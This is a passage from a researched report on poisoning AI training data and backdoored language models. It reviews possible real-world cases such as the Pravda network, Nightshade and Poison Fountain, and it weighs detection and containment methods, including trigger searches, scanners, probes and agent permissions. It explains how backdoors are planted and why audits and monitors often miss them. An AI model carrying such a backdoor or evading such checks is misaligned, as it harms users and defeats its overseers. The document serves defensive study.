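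The number of victims is harder to compare. The real malicious uploads described above had between about a hundred and a few thousand downloads before someone caught them. A tampered model that became popular could do far more damage, especially if other developers built on it, but it would first have to compete with well-known models from trusted publishers. Web poisoning could reach more people, since several large companies may train on the same crawl, but it is much less likely to do so.

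Tampered models are easier to trace than poisoned web text. An upload has an account name, a date and an exact file that investigators can compare with the original, and the site can remove it within hours. These details may not identify the person behind a throwaway account, though, and removing the upload doesn't remove copies that people have already made. Archives such as Common Crawl record the address and capture time of each page, so a researcher who knows what poisoned text to look for can find where it came from. But the researcher can't identify the page from a finished model's weights, and someone would first have to suspect that the model was poisoned.

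Recovery also differs by attack. A user who learns that a downloaded model has a backdoor can delete it and return to a clean version, but must repeat some fine-tuning. A developer with poison in the pretraining corpus may have to repeat weeks of training. If a malicious file was used to steal a user's passwords, deleting the file does not undo the theft.

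## Whether web poisoning has happened outside research

Nobody has publicly confirmed that text planted on the web changed a model outside an experiment, although security companies have caught people uploading malicious model files. Possible cases include a network of pro-Russian websites that publishes millions of articles a year, which few people read and which are perhaps intended for chatbots. Opponents of AI have also set out to spoil the data that companies scrape. Some of this material has reached Common Crawl, and one page of deliberate nonsense has reached a training corpus.

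### What would count as a case

A confirmed case of web poisoning would have to pass three tests:

1. Somebody planted or altered content in order to change a model.
2. The content entered a corpus on which a developer trained a model.
3. The model behaves differently because of it.

Without the first test, an honest mistake on a website about apple trees would count as an attack. The second is necessary because text placed on a page may not get through a crawl and filters, as Graf and colleagues showed with comments and advertisements. The third is necessary because later training can weaken what an attacker plants. In their models, instruction training removed most of a planted preference.

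The third test is the hardest to pass. A chatbot that repeats a planted claim may have found it through a live search, which leaves its weights unchanged, learned it from another source, or made it up. The best evidence would be a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the planted text, but usually only the developer could make that comparison. An outsider could at least check whether the chatbot still repeats the claim with search turned off, and whether a version trained before the text appeared repeats it too.

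Tay would not count as a case of web poisoning even if it learned from its abusers, because they manipulated the live chatbot directly, not through web-crawled text.

### A search for tampered images

Carlini and colleagues looked for real cases in which someone had bought a lapsed domain and replaced its images. They thought it plausible that this had already happened, because such attacks had been possible for years. They searched for domains that had changed hands and whose images had also changed since the dataset's release, because either change alone is common and usually innocent.

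They began with the 2018 list of 3.3 million images because they had the original pictures to compare. When they compared how the pictures looked, only one domain hosting more than ten of the images showed both signs. Its new owner was a domain squatter, who buys lapsed names to profit from them, and the site returned an advertisement for every image request. Comparing exact fingerprints added two more domains. In both cases, the registration had lapsed for a time but the owner was the same, and the images were re-encoded copies.

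The case fails the first test because the squatter wanted to show people advertisements. It might pass the second, since the squatter changed what later users of the dataset would download.

The search of LAION-400M was less thorough. The team no longer had the original images, so they compared numerical summaries of what each one showed with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images had changed, and 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of them. The researchers examined only a few thousand of these domains (around one in a thousand), including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious.

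These results are fairly good evidence that nobody had carried out a large attack of this type on the 2018 list, and weaker evidence of the same for LAION-400M. They are not evidence about text, other routes such as Wikipedia edits and comments, or anything that happened after August 2022.

### The Pravda network

The best-known possible case involving text is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimates that they publish at least 3.6 million articles a year.

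Few people read the Moscow-based network's sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, reports in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that one English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the real audience was probably AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM means large language model). NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that by promoting Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

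Dougan clearly stated a motive, and the network has spread some of his false stories. But NewsGuard does not show that he runs the network or speaks for it. A site with few readers might also exist to influence search results or impress whoever pays for it. Attempted poisoning is a reasonable guess about the network's purpose, but its operators have not confirmed it.

### Two audits of chatbots

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Its staff had tested 15 claims, using a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation for each. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reported a much lower figure.

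| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, each asked eight times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

Some news outlets treated NewsGuard's result as proof of poisoned training data. Meduza (2025), for example, reported that the network's articles had "made their way into the bots' training data". But NewsGuard's opening sentence refers to "retrieved data", meaning pages a chatbot finds while answering, although the article also discusses training later. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the articles as "finding their way into leading Western chatbots", which could mean through training or retrieval.

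The links in the answers suggest that the chatbots found the articles through web search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March. Two weeks is far too short for an article to go through crawling, curation, pretraining and post-training. The audit is good evidence that the network's stories reached chatbot users, but it does not establish that any of them reached a training corpus.

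Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have published little about. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find nothing better than a Pravda page. Three of their 13 questions were about claims that major news organisations had covered and debunked, and no answer to these linked to a Pravda site. The 34 answers that did were all responses to narrower questions, which the researchers either took from NewsGuard or based on details found only in Pravda stories. Only four of the 34 cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

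They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its coding scheme, and for counting answers as misinformation even when they flagged a claim as doubtful. NewsGuard's scoring rules partly support the last criticism, since an answer could count as misinformation even if it came with "a caveat urging caution". This rule and the prompts designed to produce misinformation probably explain some of the gap between the two figures. The teams also tested different chatbots on different claims, weeks apart.

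Data voids explain the links convincingly, but they are weaker evidence against poisoned training data. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to show up across all kinds of questions. However, planted text might well have the most influence on obscure subjects, because the corpus contains little else about them. Poisoning could therefore produce the same pattern as a search that finds only bad sources.

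One of the researchers' own results also doesn't fully fit their explanation. Google's Gemini gave about two thirds of the answers that supported false claims, yet it never linked to a Pravda site. It could have found the claims on other websites, learned them in training or made them up. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out invention, but it is less likely because several chatbots gave similar false answers to the same questions. Neither audit examined a training corpus.

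### Propaganda in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, came closer to testing the training route. It reports that Common Crawl had archived 37 articles from the network's English-language site by November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all of these were in one monthly crawl of two billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it. But 40,000 articles is far more than 250 documents, and the small share may matter less on a subject that few other pages cover.

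To test whether a model had learned any of this material, the researchers gave it the opening of a known article and checked whether it would continue with the rest. A model could hardly do this unless it had trained on that article or a copy. The test works best on models without post-training, and few large ones are public. The researchers chose Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, but its training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network had published most of its articles. The test therefore couldn't show whether the network had poisoned any model.

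In January 2023 the Russian state broadcaster RT published a story repeating a Kremlin falsehood about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. Llama did reproduce this older article almost word for word, which is strong evidence that state propaganda has entered the training corpus of a major model. But RT writes for a large human audience, and nothing suggests that it published this story to influence AI. DFRLab also didn't test whether the article changed Llama's answers to ordinary questions about Ukraine, and a model can recite a false story but still describe it as false when asked.

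In the same test, the researchers could not get Llama to reproduce any content from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. They conclude that a page in Common Crawl will not necessarily end up in a model's training data. Llama may instead have been trained on the pages without memorising them, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

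The results for Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, were mixed. Common Crawl had saved many of its pages without their article text, for the same reason that it misses most advertisements. Yet Llama could reproduce a Chinese state broadcaster's press release that the group's sites had carried, and phone numbers from commercial announcements. DFRLab observes that whether content gets into training data often seems to depend on chance.

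DFRLab says that training data "has already been compromised", which is fair if it means only that some corpora contain propaganda. It also predicts that the Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future models, but its own results with Doppelgänger are a reason to doubt this.

The network's claims could also reach a corpus through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly used Pravda sites as sources. A developer who blocked every Pravda address would still collect those Wikipedia articles. But a citation doesn't show that the editor wanted to influence a model, or that any model learned the claim.

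### Artists and website owners who spoil their data

Some opponents of AI say openly that they want to damage models, so their intent is easier to establish. Many are artists or website owners who object to companies training on their work without permission. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes data poisoning as an act of protest and a real security concern, with a large risk of collateral damage.

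The most popular tool among artists is Nightshade, which academic researchers released in January 2024. It alters pictures slightly so that an image generator trained on them learns false associations. Zhang and colleagues, who found a page of nonsense in the FineWeb corpus, report that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in five days. In an experiment, its makers corrupted a well-known generator's response to a particular request with fewer than 100 altered images. Other researchers have since found that such protections weaken when developers adapt their training or process the images first.

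The number of downloads shows that many artists wanted such a tool, but not how many altered pictures they published, how many of those a developer collected, or whether the pictures did any harm. No public report seems to trace a fault in a released image generator to Nightshade.

Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, is an attempt to sabotage language models, according to Futurism. The people behind it are anonymous. The Register reports that its source works for a major US technology company and that Anthropic's published research on data poisoning inspired the project.

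The project may be smaller than the publicity suggests. Zhang and colleagues studied the Reddit forum devoted to it and found that the project's developer had written more than half of the posts. About 40% of the discussions included claims that the poison worked, and 16% included doubts. The team also checked some of the supposed poison by hand and could identify no error in nearly a third of it.

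The experiment with 250 documents also provides little evidence that this type of attack would work. It planted a response to a trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's errors have no trigger and seem meant to make models worse in general, an effect that depends on the poisoning rate. Zhang and colleagues found 14 Poison Fountain documents in six months of Common Crawl, or about one page in a billion. That is almost certainly too few to make a model trained on that archive worse. Commercial crawlers may have collected much more, but their operators don't disclose what they fetch or store.

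A page from the tarpit Nepenthes got as far as the FineWeb dataset, but one page among hundreds of millions is unlikely to have measurably affected a model.

### False stories that chatbots found by searching

Several widely reported poisoning successes happened too quickly to involve training. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an entirely false web page about the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters, with the journalist ranked first. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the story. They must have found the page by searching, because no developer crawls, filters, trains and releases a model in a day, although Schneier presents the case as poisoned training data.

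AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses poisoning AI. Misinformation groups once got an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary was a search feature, and the article does not show that the claim entered any model's training corpus.

These incidents show that people can easily change what chatbots tell users by publishing falsehoods. A developer or search company can correct such an answer by removing the page from the search results, without retraining the model. However, a later crawl could still collect the page, and the falsehood could then become training data.

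AI developers have also published warnings about what poisoned data can do, but these are not reports that poisoning has happened through the web. For example, Microsoft's security researchers describe in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and altered models can lead coding agents to run malicious code (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026).

### Why the lack of confirmed cases proves little

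None of the candidates passes all three tests.

| Candidate | Intended to change a model? | In a training corpus? | Changed a model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squatter's advertisements | No | Possibly | Unknown |
| Pravda network | Probably | Unknown, though in Common Crawl | Unknown |
| RT's laboratory story | No sign of it | Almost certainly | Memorised, but effect on answers unknown |
| Nightshade | Yes | Unknown | Only in experiments |
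| Poison Fountain | Yes | Unknown, though in Common Crawl | Unknown |
| Nepenthes page | Not its main purpose | Yes | Unknown, but unlikely |
| Hot-dog story | No, a test of chatbots' answers | Not when chatbots repeated it | Only through search |

How much this should reassure anyone depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a real case. Let *d* be the chance that a successful attack would have become public by now. If there are no confirmed cases, then

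odds of an attack afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − *d*)

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a successful attack has happened. The lack of confirmed cases should lower their estimate to about 9% if *d*, the chance that such an attack would have been confirmed, is 90%, but only to about 47% if *d* is 10%.

For a hidden backdoor, *d* is probably low. The attacker has good reason to keep quiet, ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, and a user who stumbled on it might take the result for an ordinary chatbot mistake. Outsiders can't search a commercial corpus for the planted text. The developer can, but would have to know what to look for and might not disclose what it found.

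If planted text had made a popular chatbot noticeably worse, users would have complained and campaigners would have claimed the credit. The absence of such a case is reasonable evidence that protest campaigns have not yet done serious harm to a major model. Claims of success also need some caution, because campaigners want attention and, as Alyukov and colleagues point out, Kremlin operations often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

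None of this makes hidden backdoors likely. If *d* is low, the absence of cases barely changes a person's estimate, whether high or low. The estimate then has to rest on other things, such as how much an attack costs, who would want to carry one out and whether they have easier options.

Better evidence about the Pravda network may come soon. Most of its pages entered Common Crawl after November 2024, and DFRLab expects that capable open models may only now be training on them. Once developers release large models trained on more recent data, researchers can repeat the test that worked on RT's article.

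## Whether defenders can detect or limit poisoning

Outsiders can usually look for signs of poisoning only once a model is finished. Its developer can screen the corpus before training, test the finished model, and restrict what it can do in use. Corpus filters remove a lot of bad text, but seldom because it is poisoned. Tests of finished models find many simple backdoors but miss others. Restrictions on a deployed agent are the most dependable defence because they work even if nobody has found the backdoor. They prevent harmful actions but not bad answers.

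### Keeping source records and choosing sources

A source record shows where a document came from, when a crawler captured it and what the developer did to it afterwards. If a site about pruning apple trees turns out to belong to a prankster, a developer with good records can find all its pages and leave them out of the next model's training data. Without records, the developer would have to search billions of documents for the text itself. But somebody has to discover the prankster first, and a page's address doesn't identify who wrote the comments on it.

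Hu and colleagues suggest that developers prefer trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous web text. This would reduce the risk but leave developers with much less text to rely on, since about three quarters of Olmo's pretraining text came from Common Crawl, and nobody can vet the owners of 34 million domains. Even well-run sites such as Wikipedia publish text written by strangers. Relying on trusted sources is therefore more realistic for the smaller datasets used in post-training. Hashes, delayed snapshots and separate handling of comments each address one route into a corpus, but none of them would stop a hostile owner from publishing poisoned text on their own site.

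### Screening the text

Ordinary filters can hardly tell poisoned text from clean text. Zhang and colleagues, who traced anti-AI material through Common Crawl, took three poisoned datasets that had worked on models in earlier research and ran each through the same filters as its clean counterpart. The shares of poisoned and clean text that survived never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests a larger share of the poisoned text survived. One set of reviews did lose 3.4 points to a perplexity filter, but the published pipelines don't use that filter.

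Quality classifiers can rate poisoned text as worth keeping more often than ordinary text. The one used for the DCLM corpus rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages.

*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter designed to find poison in datasets that combine images and text. Across 19 poisoned datasets, the filter caught an average of 98.4% of the poison and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean examples. The best of the older filters in the comparison caught 46.9% and wrongly removed 23.0%.

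Those results may not carry over to plain text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test that mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean ones on mathematics. The filters looked for unusual examples, but the poisoned ones read like normal, relevant training material, so most filters found none of them and the best missed more than half. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed more generally, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misbehave.

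### A filter run over a billion documents

Suppose a corpus contains a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a developer has a text filter as accurate as TraceGuard was on its own data. Then

poisoned documents caught = 0.984 × 250 = 246

clean documents flagged ≈ 0.054 × 1,000,000,000 = 54 million

Only about one flagged document in 220,000 is poisoned. One person reading all the flagged documents at a minute each would need about 450 working years. If the false-alarm rate were only 0.1%, a million clean documents would still be flagged, about 4,000 for every poisoned one, and reading them would take eight years.

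The developer could instead discard everything the filter flags without reading it. Losing 5.4% of the corpus matters little to developers who already throw away most of what they collect, though it would matter more if the false alarms were concentrated in one dialect or technical subject. False alarms therefore make it hard to find out whether anyone has poisoned a corpus, but they don't necessarily prevent the developer from removing the poison.

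Missed documents are the bigger problem. In this example the filter misses only four, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few for their gibberish backdoor. But a large campaign might get far more than 250 documents as far as the filter. If *P* poisoned documents reach it and fewer than 100 may remain, the filter has to catch a share greater than

1 − 100 / *P*

| Poisoned documents that reach the filter | Share it must catch |
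|---|---|
| 250 | more than 60% |
| 1,000 | more than 90% |
| 10,000 | more than 99% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% |

By this calculation, Hu and colleagues are right that filters must catch almost all the poison from a large campaign, but a mediocre filter could defeat a small one. The threshold of 100 comes from one simple behaviour and could be different for others. The calculation also assumes that the filter catches or misses each document independently. Documents written for the same purpose may resemble each other, in which case a filter could catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

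Checking a random sample is useful only when poison is fairly common. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) had a language model rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for anything worrying. The model identified poisoned conversations even when they made up about 3% of the data, although its ratings became less precise as the share fell. In the billion-document corpus, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains any poison is about one in 40,000.

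### The 2024 trigger-finding competition

If poison gets into the corpus, the developer can still look for a backdoor in the trained model, for example by searching for its trigger. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest, held alongside a machine-learning conference, that tested how well people could do this. The organisers trained five copies of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests, and planted a different trigger in each by poisoning 25% of the human-preference data. When the trigger followed a question, the model would give a harmful answer.

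Contestants received the model files and a second model that scored how safe an answer was. They had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, even a five-token string has

32,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²²

possibilities, far too many to try one by one.

The organisers added up the average safety scores from the five models, so a lower total meant a more successful search. The total was 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the real triggers. The top three of the 12 valid entries scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4. One contestant recovered one trigger exactly and all but the last character of another.

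The contestants achieved these results with advantages that a real defender would lack. They knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, and the organisers gave them hints about the triggers. The two best entries also relied on comparing the five models with each other. All five had started out the same, so any token whose internal representation had changed unusually in one model was likely to be part of that model's trigger. A developer with a single suspect model could not make this comparison.

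For one of the models, the winning team found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. A string that makes a model misbehave may therefore be an accidental weakness, so finding one doesn't prove that anybody planted a backdoor.

### Microsoft's scanner for downloadable models

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that needs neither related models nor any idea of what the trigger is. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it on their finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they trained on. It works in four steps:

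1. The scanner prompts the model to recite fragments of its training data, using 510 different settings.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It adds each piece to a few ordinary questions and checks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the piece almost separately from the question, its output becomes less varied, and its answers move away from the normal ones.
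4. It tests the ten most suspicious pieces on more questions and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response and five of the six that produced insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a comparison across four model families, it detected 67% to 100% of the fixed-response backdoors. One earlier method detected 43% to 92% in the three families where it finished in time, and another detected 0% to 67%.

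The scanner doesn't always have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate a backdoor. In one case, the scanner found text that didn't resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the amount of insecure code the model wrote.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 5%, the scanner would have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13. At that rate, scanning Hugging Face's 3.27 million public models would produce more than 160,000 false alarms.

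It is also unclear how well the scanner would work on backdoors from web text, because Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only backdoors that came from fine-tuning. A model might memorize a few hundred poisoned pages scattered through months of pretraining less well than it memorizes fine-tuning data. Models don't always memorize fine-tuning data well, either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to get one of their own backdoored models to recite its poisoned data, but only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

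The last step also needs a suitable measure of bad behaviour. The researchers used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code, so the scanner could find a trigger but fail to detect the behaviour it causes. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on fixed responses and should be only one part of a wider defence. The company that owns a commercial model can therefore use the scanner, but a customer who only has access to the model over the internet can't.

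### Tests on a wider range of backdoors

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, so that researchers could compare detection methods. The planted behaviours included answering harmful requests, labelling dangerous text as safe and speaking badly of a particular person. In the tests, the defender has the model files and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

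In one test, the researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, and ranked them by attack success rate. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. This shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger after trying it, but not that a defender could find one, because the researchers had included the real trigger in the test. A defender could feasibly try every token in a vocabulary to find a one-token trigger, but longer triggers soon have too many possible combinations to try.

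Three searches used more sophisticated methods, improving a string step by step with the model's internal calculations, but none recovered a trigger. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, as the winning team had in 2024. In one model meant to label text as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens produced the wrong label, so the trigger's high rank was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues found that measuring how strongly each string interacts with the model's weights could remove most of these false leads.

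The researchers conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. But they think a model that misbehaves in response to many different strings is suspicious in itself, and that a cautious developer could decline to release it without finding out why it misbehaves.

Some of the backdoors also changed scores on a standard test of truthfulness by up to 10%, although average scores across four general tests stayed within about 2.5% of those of clean models. Ordinary tests usually miss backdoors, and this exception wouldn't help a real defender much, because the researchers could see the change only by comparing against a matching clean model they had trained, which a defender wouldn't have.

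Knowing exactly what a backdoor does is not always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer the trigger from the behaviour when the trigger was an idea rather than a particular string. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of a trigger from the weights alone, without running the model, but the method fails against an attacker who plans for it.

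Most of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The trading firm Jane Street set a harder puzzle with three backdoored copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a participant, zxsimon, reports that their team first tried sending the models large numbers of varied prompts, and lists this among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

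### Watching a model's internal activity

A defender can look for signs inside the model that a backdoor is active, rather than search for the trigger. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates from these numbers whether the model is about to misbehave.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites earlier laboratory work in which probes scored above 99% on models with deliberately planted backdoors. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a random normal case. Some of the probes were trained only on general examples that gave no hint of the trigger. The paper cautions that the signs these probes detect may look different in another family of models or in a backdoor designed to evade a known probe.

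Even a probe that scores 99% could produce many false alarms in use if real cases are rare, as in the billion-document corpus. If a backdoor is active in one conversation in a million, and the probe wrongly flags one normal conversation in a thousand, it will raise about a thousand false alarms for each real case.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. The researchers broke the models' activations down into simpler patterns, some of which separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Suppressing certain patterns stopped the language switch, but a pattern that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, so their results are better evidence about how a backdoor works than about whether anyone could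 discover one.

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method is meant to find unknown triggers. They train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect model's normal behavior but not the backdoor, because none of those prompts sets it off. The researchers then run both models on thousands of other prompts and look for those on which their activations still differ. Prompts that are only related to the trigger can also stand out. If the suspect model had the Plumbury backdoor, for example, questions about similar towns might rank high enough to give the defender a clue.

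The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts this way for eight backdoored models and scored each ranking by how near the top the relevant groups came, with 1 as a perfect score. The method scored 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. When they trained a backdoor to escape detection, they couldn't hide it without making it less effective.

The method produces a list for a person to read and does not establish that the model is poisoned. It also requires a clean model to start from and some prompts related to the backdoor. The researchers specified a few groups of related prompts themselves, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. If the trigger is a meaningless string, there may be few related prompts that could reveal it.

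### Trying to provoke the behaviour

Backdoors are hardest to detect for someone who can only send messages to the model. Lamerton and Roger trained models with up to 32 billion parameters to encourage harmful acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when a user's messages met certain conditions. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met the conditions and behaved normally in nearly all others.

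The researchers then acted as auditors and tried five ways of exposing the behaviour, such as questioning the model directly or writing the beginning of its answer. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured found nothing, even if they knew what conditions set off the behaviour. An automated auditing program couldn't reliably tell these models from normal ones either. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, direct questioning exposed the behaviour in at most 17% of attempts.

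This is a serious weakness of audits that rely on conversation alone, although the test used only 30 answers for each combination of model, method and level of knowledge. An auditor who collected more answers would find more. Checking the training data is also worthwhile, because poison that went undetected in conversation was fairly easy to notice in the training examples.

### Limiting what a deployed agent can do

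A backdoored agent causes damage through actions such as running a command or sending a file. The operator can control these actions without knowing the trigger or suspecting that there is one.

Suppose the owner of the apple-pruning site uses an agent to update its pages. The owner can give it permission to edit those pages and nothing else, so that it can't read emails or saved passwords. The owner can also run it on a separate virtual machine that connects only to the addresses the job requires. If a backdoor then made the agent run a harmful program, that program would have access to little that it could steal or destroy. The owner could also require the agent to wait for approval before taking actions that remain risky, such as deleting the whole site.

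Hu and colleagues recommend all of these measures, along with classifiers that check each action before it happens. They argue that monitoring actions is more practical than guaranteeing clean data. Monitoring is particularly useful if everyday wording triggers the backdoor, because nobody could remove such wording from users' requests. They did not test these defences on their own agents. Still, how often the backdoor produces a harmful command makes no difference if the agent has no means of carrying it out.

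A firm restriction is safer than a monitor that usually works. If a monitor stops 99% of harmful commands and a backdoor produces 50 of them across a company, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The monitor would very probably catch the first attempt, and a single alarm might be enough for the company to withdraw the agent.

An agent that must keep stopping for permission saves its owner less time, and a person who has approved a hundred harmless requests may not read the next one carefully. Restricting an agent's actions also does little to prevent harm from what it writes. No permission setting would stop a chatbot from giving some users worse advice or answering with nonsense. A coding agent can write insecure software without exceeding its permissions, so someone has to review and test its code as they would a colleague's.

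### What official guidance and the law ask for

In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and their remedies. Two months later, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued *AI Data Security*, a guide to protecting the data AI systems use. Neither document is binding. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is law, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring.

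| | NIST taxonomy | US-led guidance | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | No | No | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| Training data | Clean the data and check downloads against hashes | Use reliable sources, track where data came from, and check hashes and signatures | Take measures against manipulated training data, "where appropriate" |
| Models from others | Treat them as components that may be compromised | Ask suppliers to certify that they used no data known to be compromised | Take measures against manipulated pretrained components |
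| Use | Design applications to limit the harm a compromised model can do | Control access to data and reassess the risks regularly | Make the system resilient to outsiders' attempts to change how it behaves |

The US-led guidance is the most practical of the three for somebody assembling a corpus, because it discusses both split-view and frontrunning poisoning and recommends specific checks. The certificates it requests have the same weakness as model signing, since an honest supplier may not know about the poisoning.

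NIST's advice to design around a possibly compromised model fits the experimental evidence better, because detection methods still miss backdoors. But NIST's taxonomy is mainly a reference work, and developers are not required to follow it.

Article 15 is legally binding but much less specific. It requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, but does not specify how much poison a filter must catch or which tests a model must pass. It covers high-risk systems, and an ordinary chatbot is not automatically one. Article 15 may therefore not apply to the company that trained the chatbot's model, even though it applies to another company that builds a hiring tool on the same model. A regulator could check whether either company kept source records and restricted what its system can do, but could not demand proof that the model has no backdoor, because no existing test can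 provide it.

### Moving second against needing one success

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders because defenders move second. A web poisoner can't revise the text after a crawler has copied it, but defenders can use a scanner invented in 2026 to check a model released in 2023.

A poisoning attack has to pass every stage to do harm, so a defender can stop it at any one of them. The text must reach the corpus, survive the filters, affect what the model learns, last through post-training and escape detection, and then the trigger must appear when the model is able to do harm. An attacker who tries many times needs only one success, but combining defenses makes each attempt less likely to succeed. If a filter, a scan and a permission setting failed independently in a half, a quarter and a tenth of cases, only one attack in 80 would get past all three.

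Several layers of protection may all fail for the same reason against a backdoor that produces subtly worse answers. Such a backdoor is hard to notice in the corpus, hard to trigger in an audit and impossible to stop by restricting the model's permissions.

Acting after the attacker also helps defenders less against tampered downloads, because whoever uploads the model can study the published defences first. It helps only while the defender still controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it the day someone finds a backdoor, but a developer who has released the weights can only warn people and publish a clean version.
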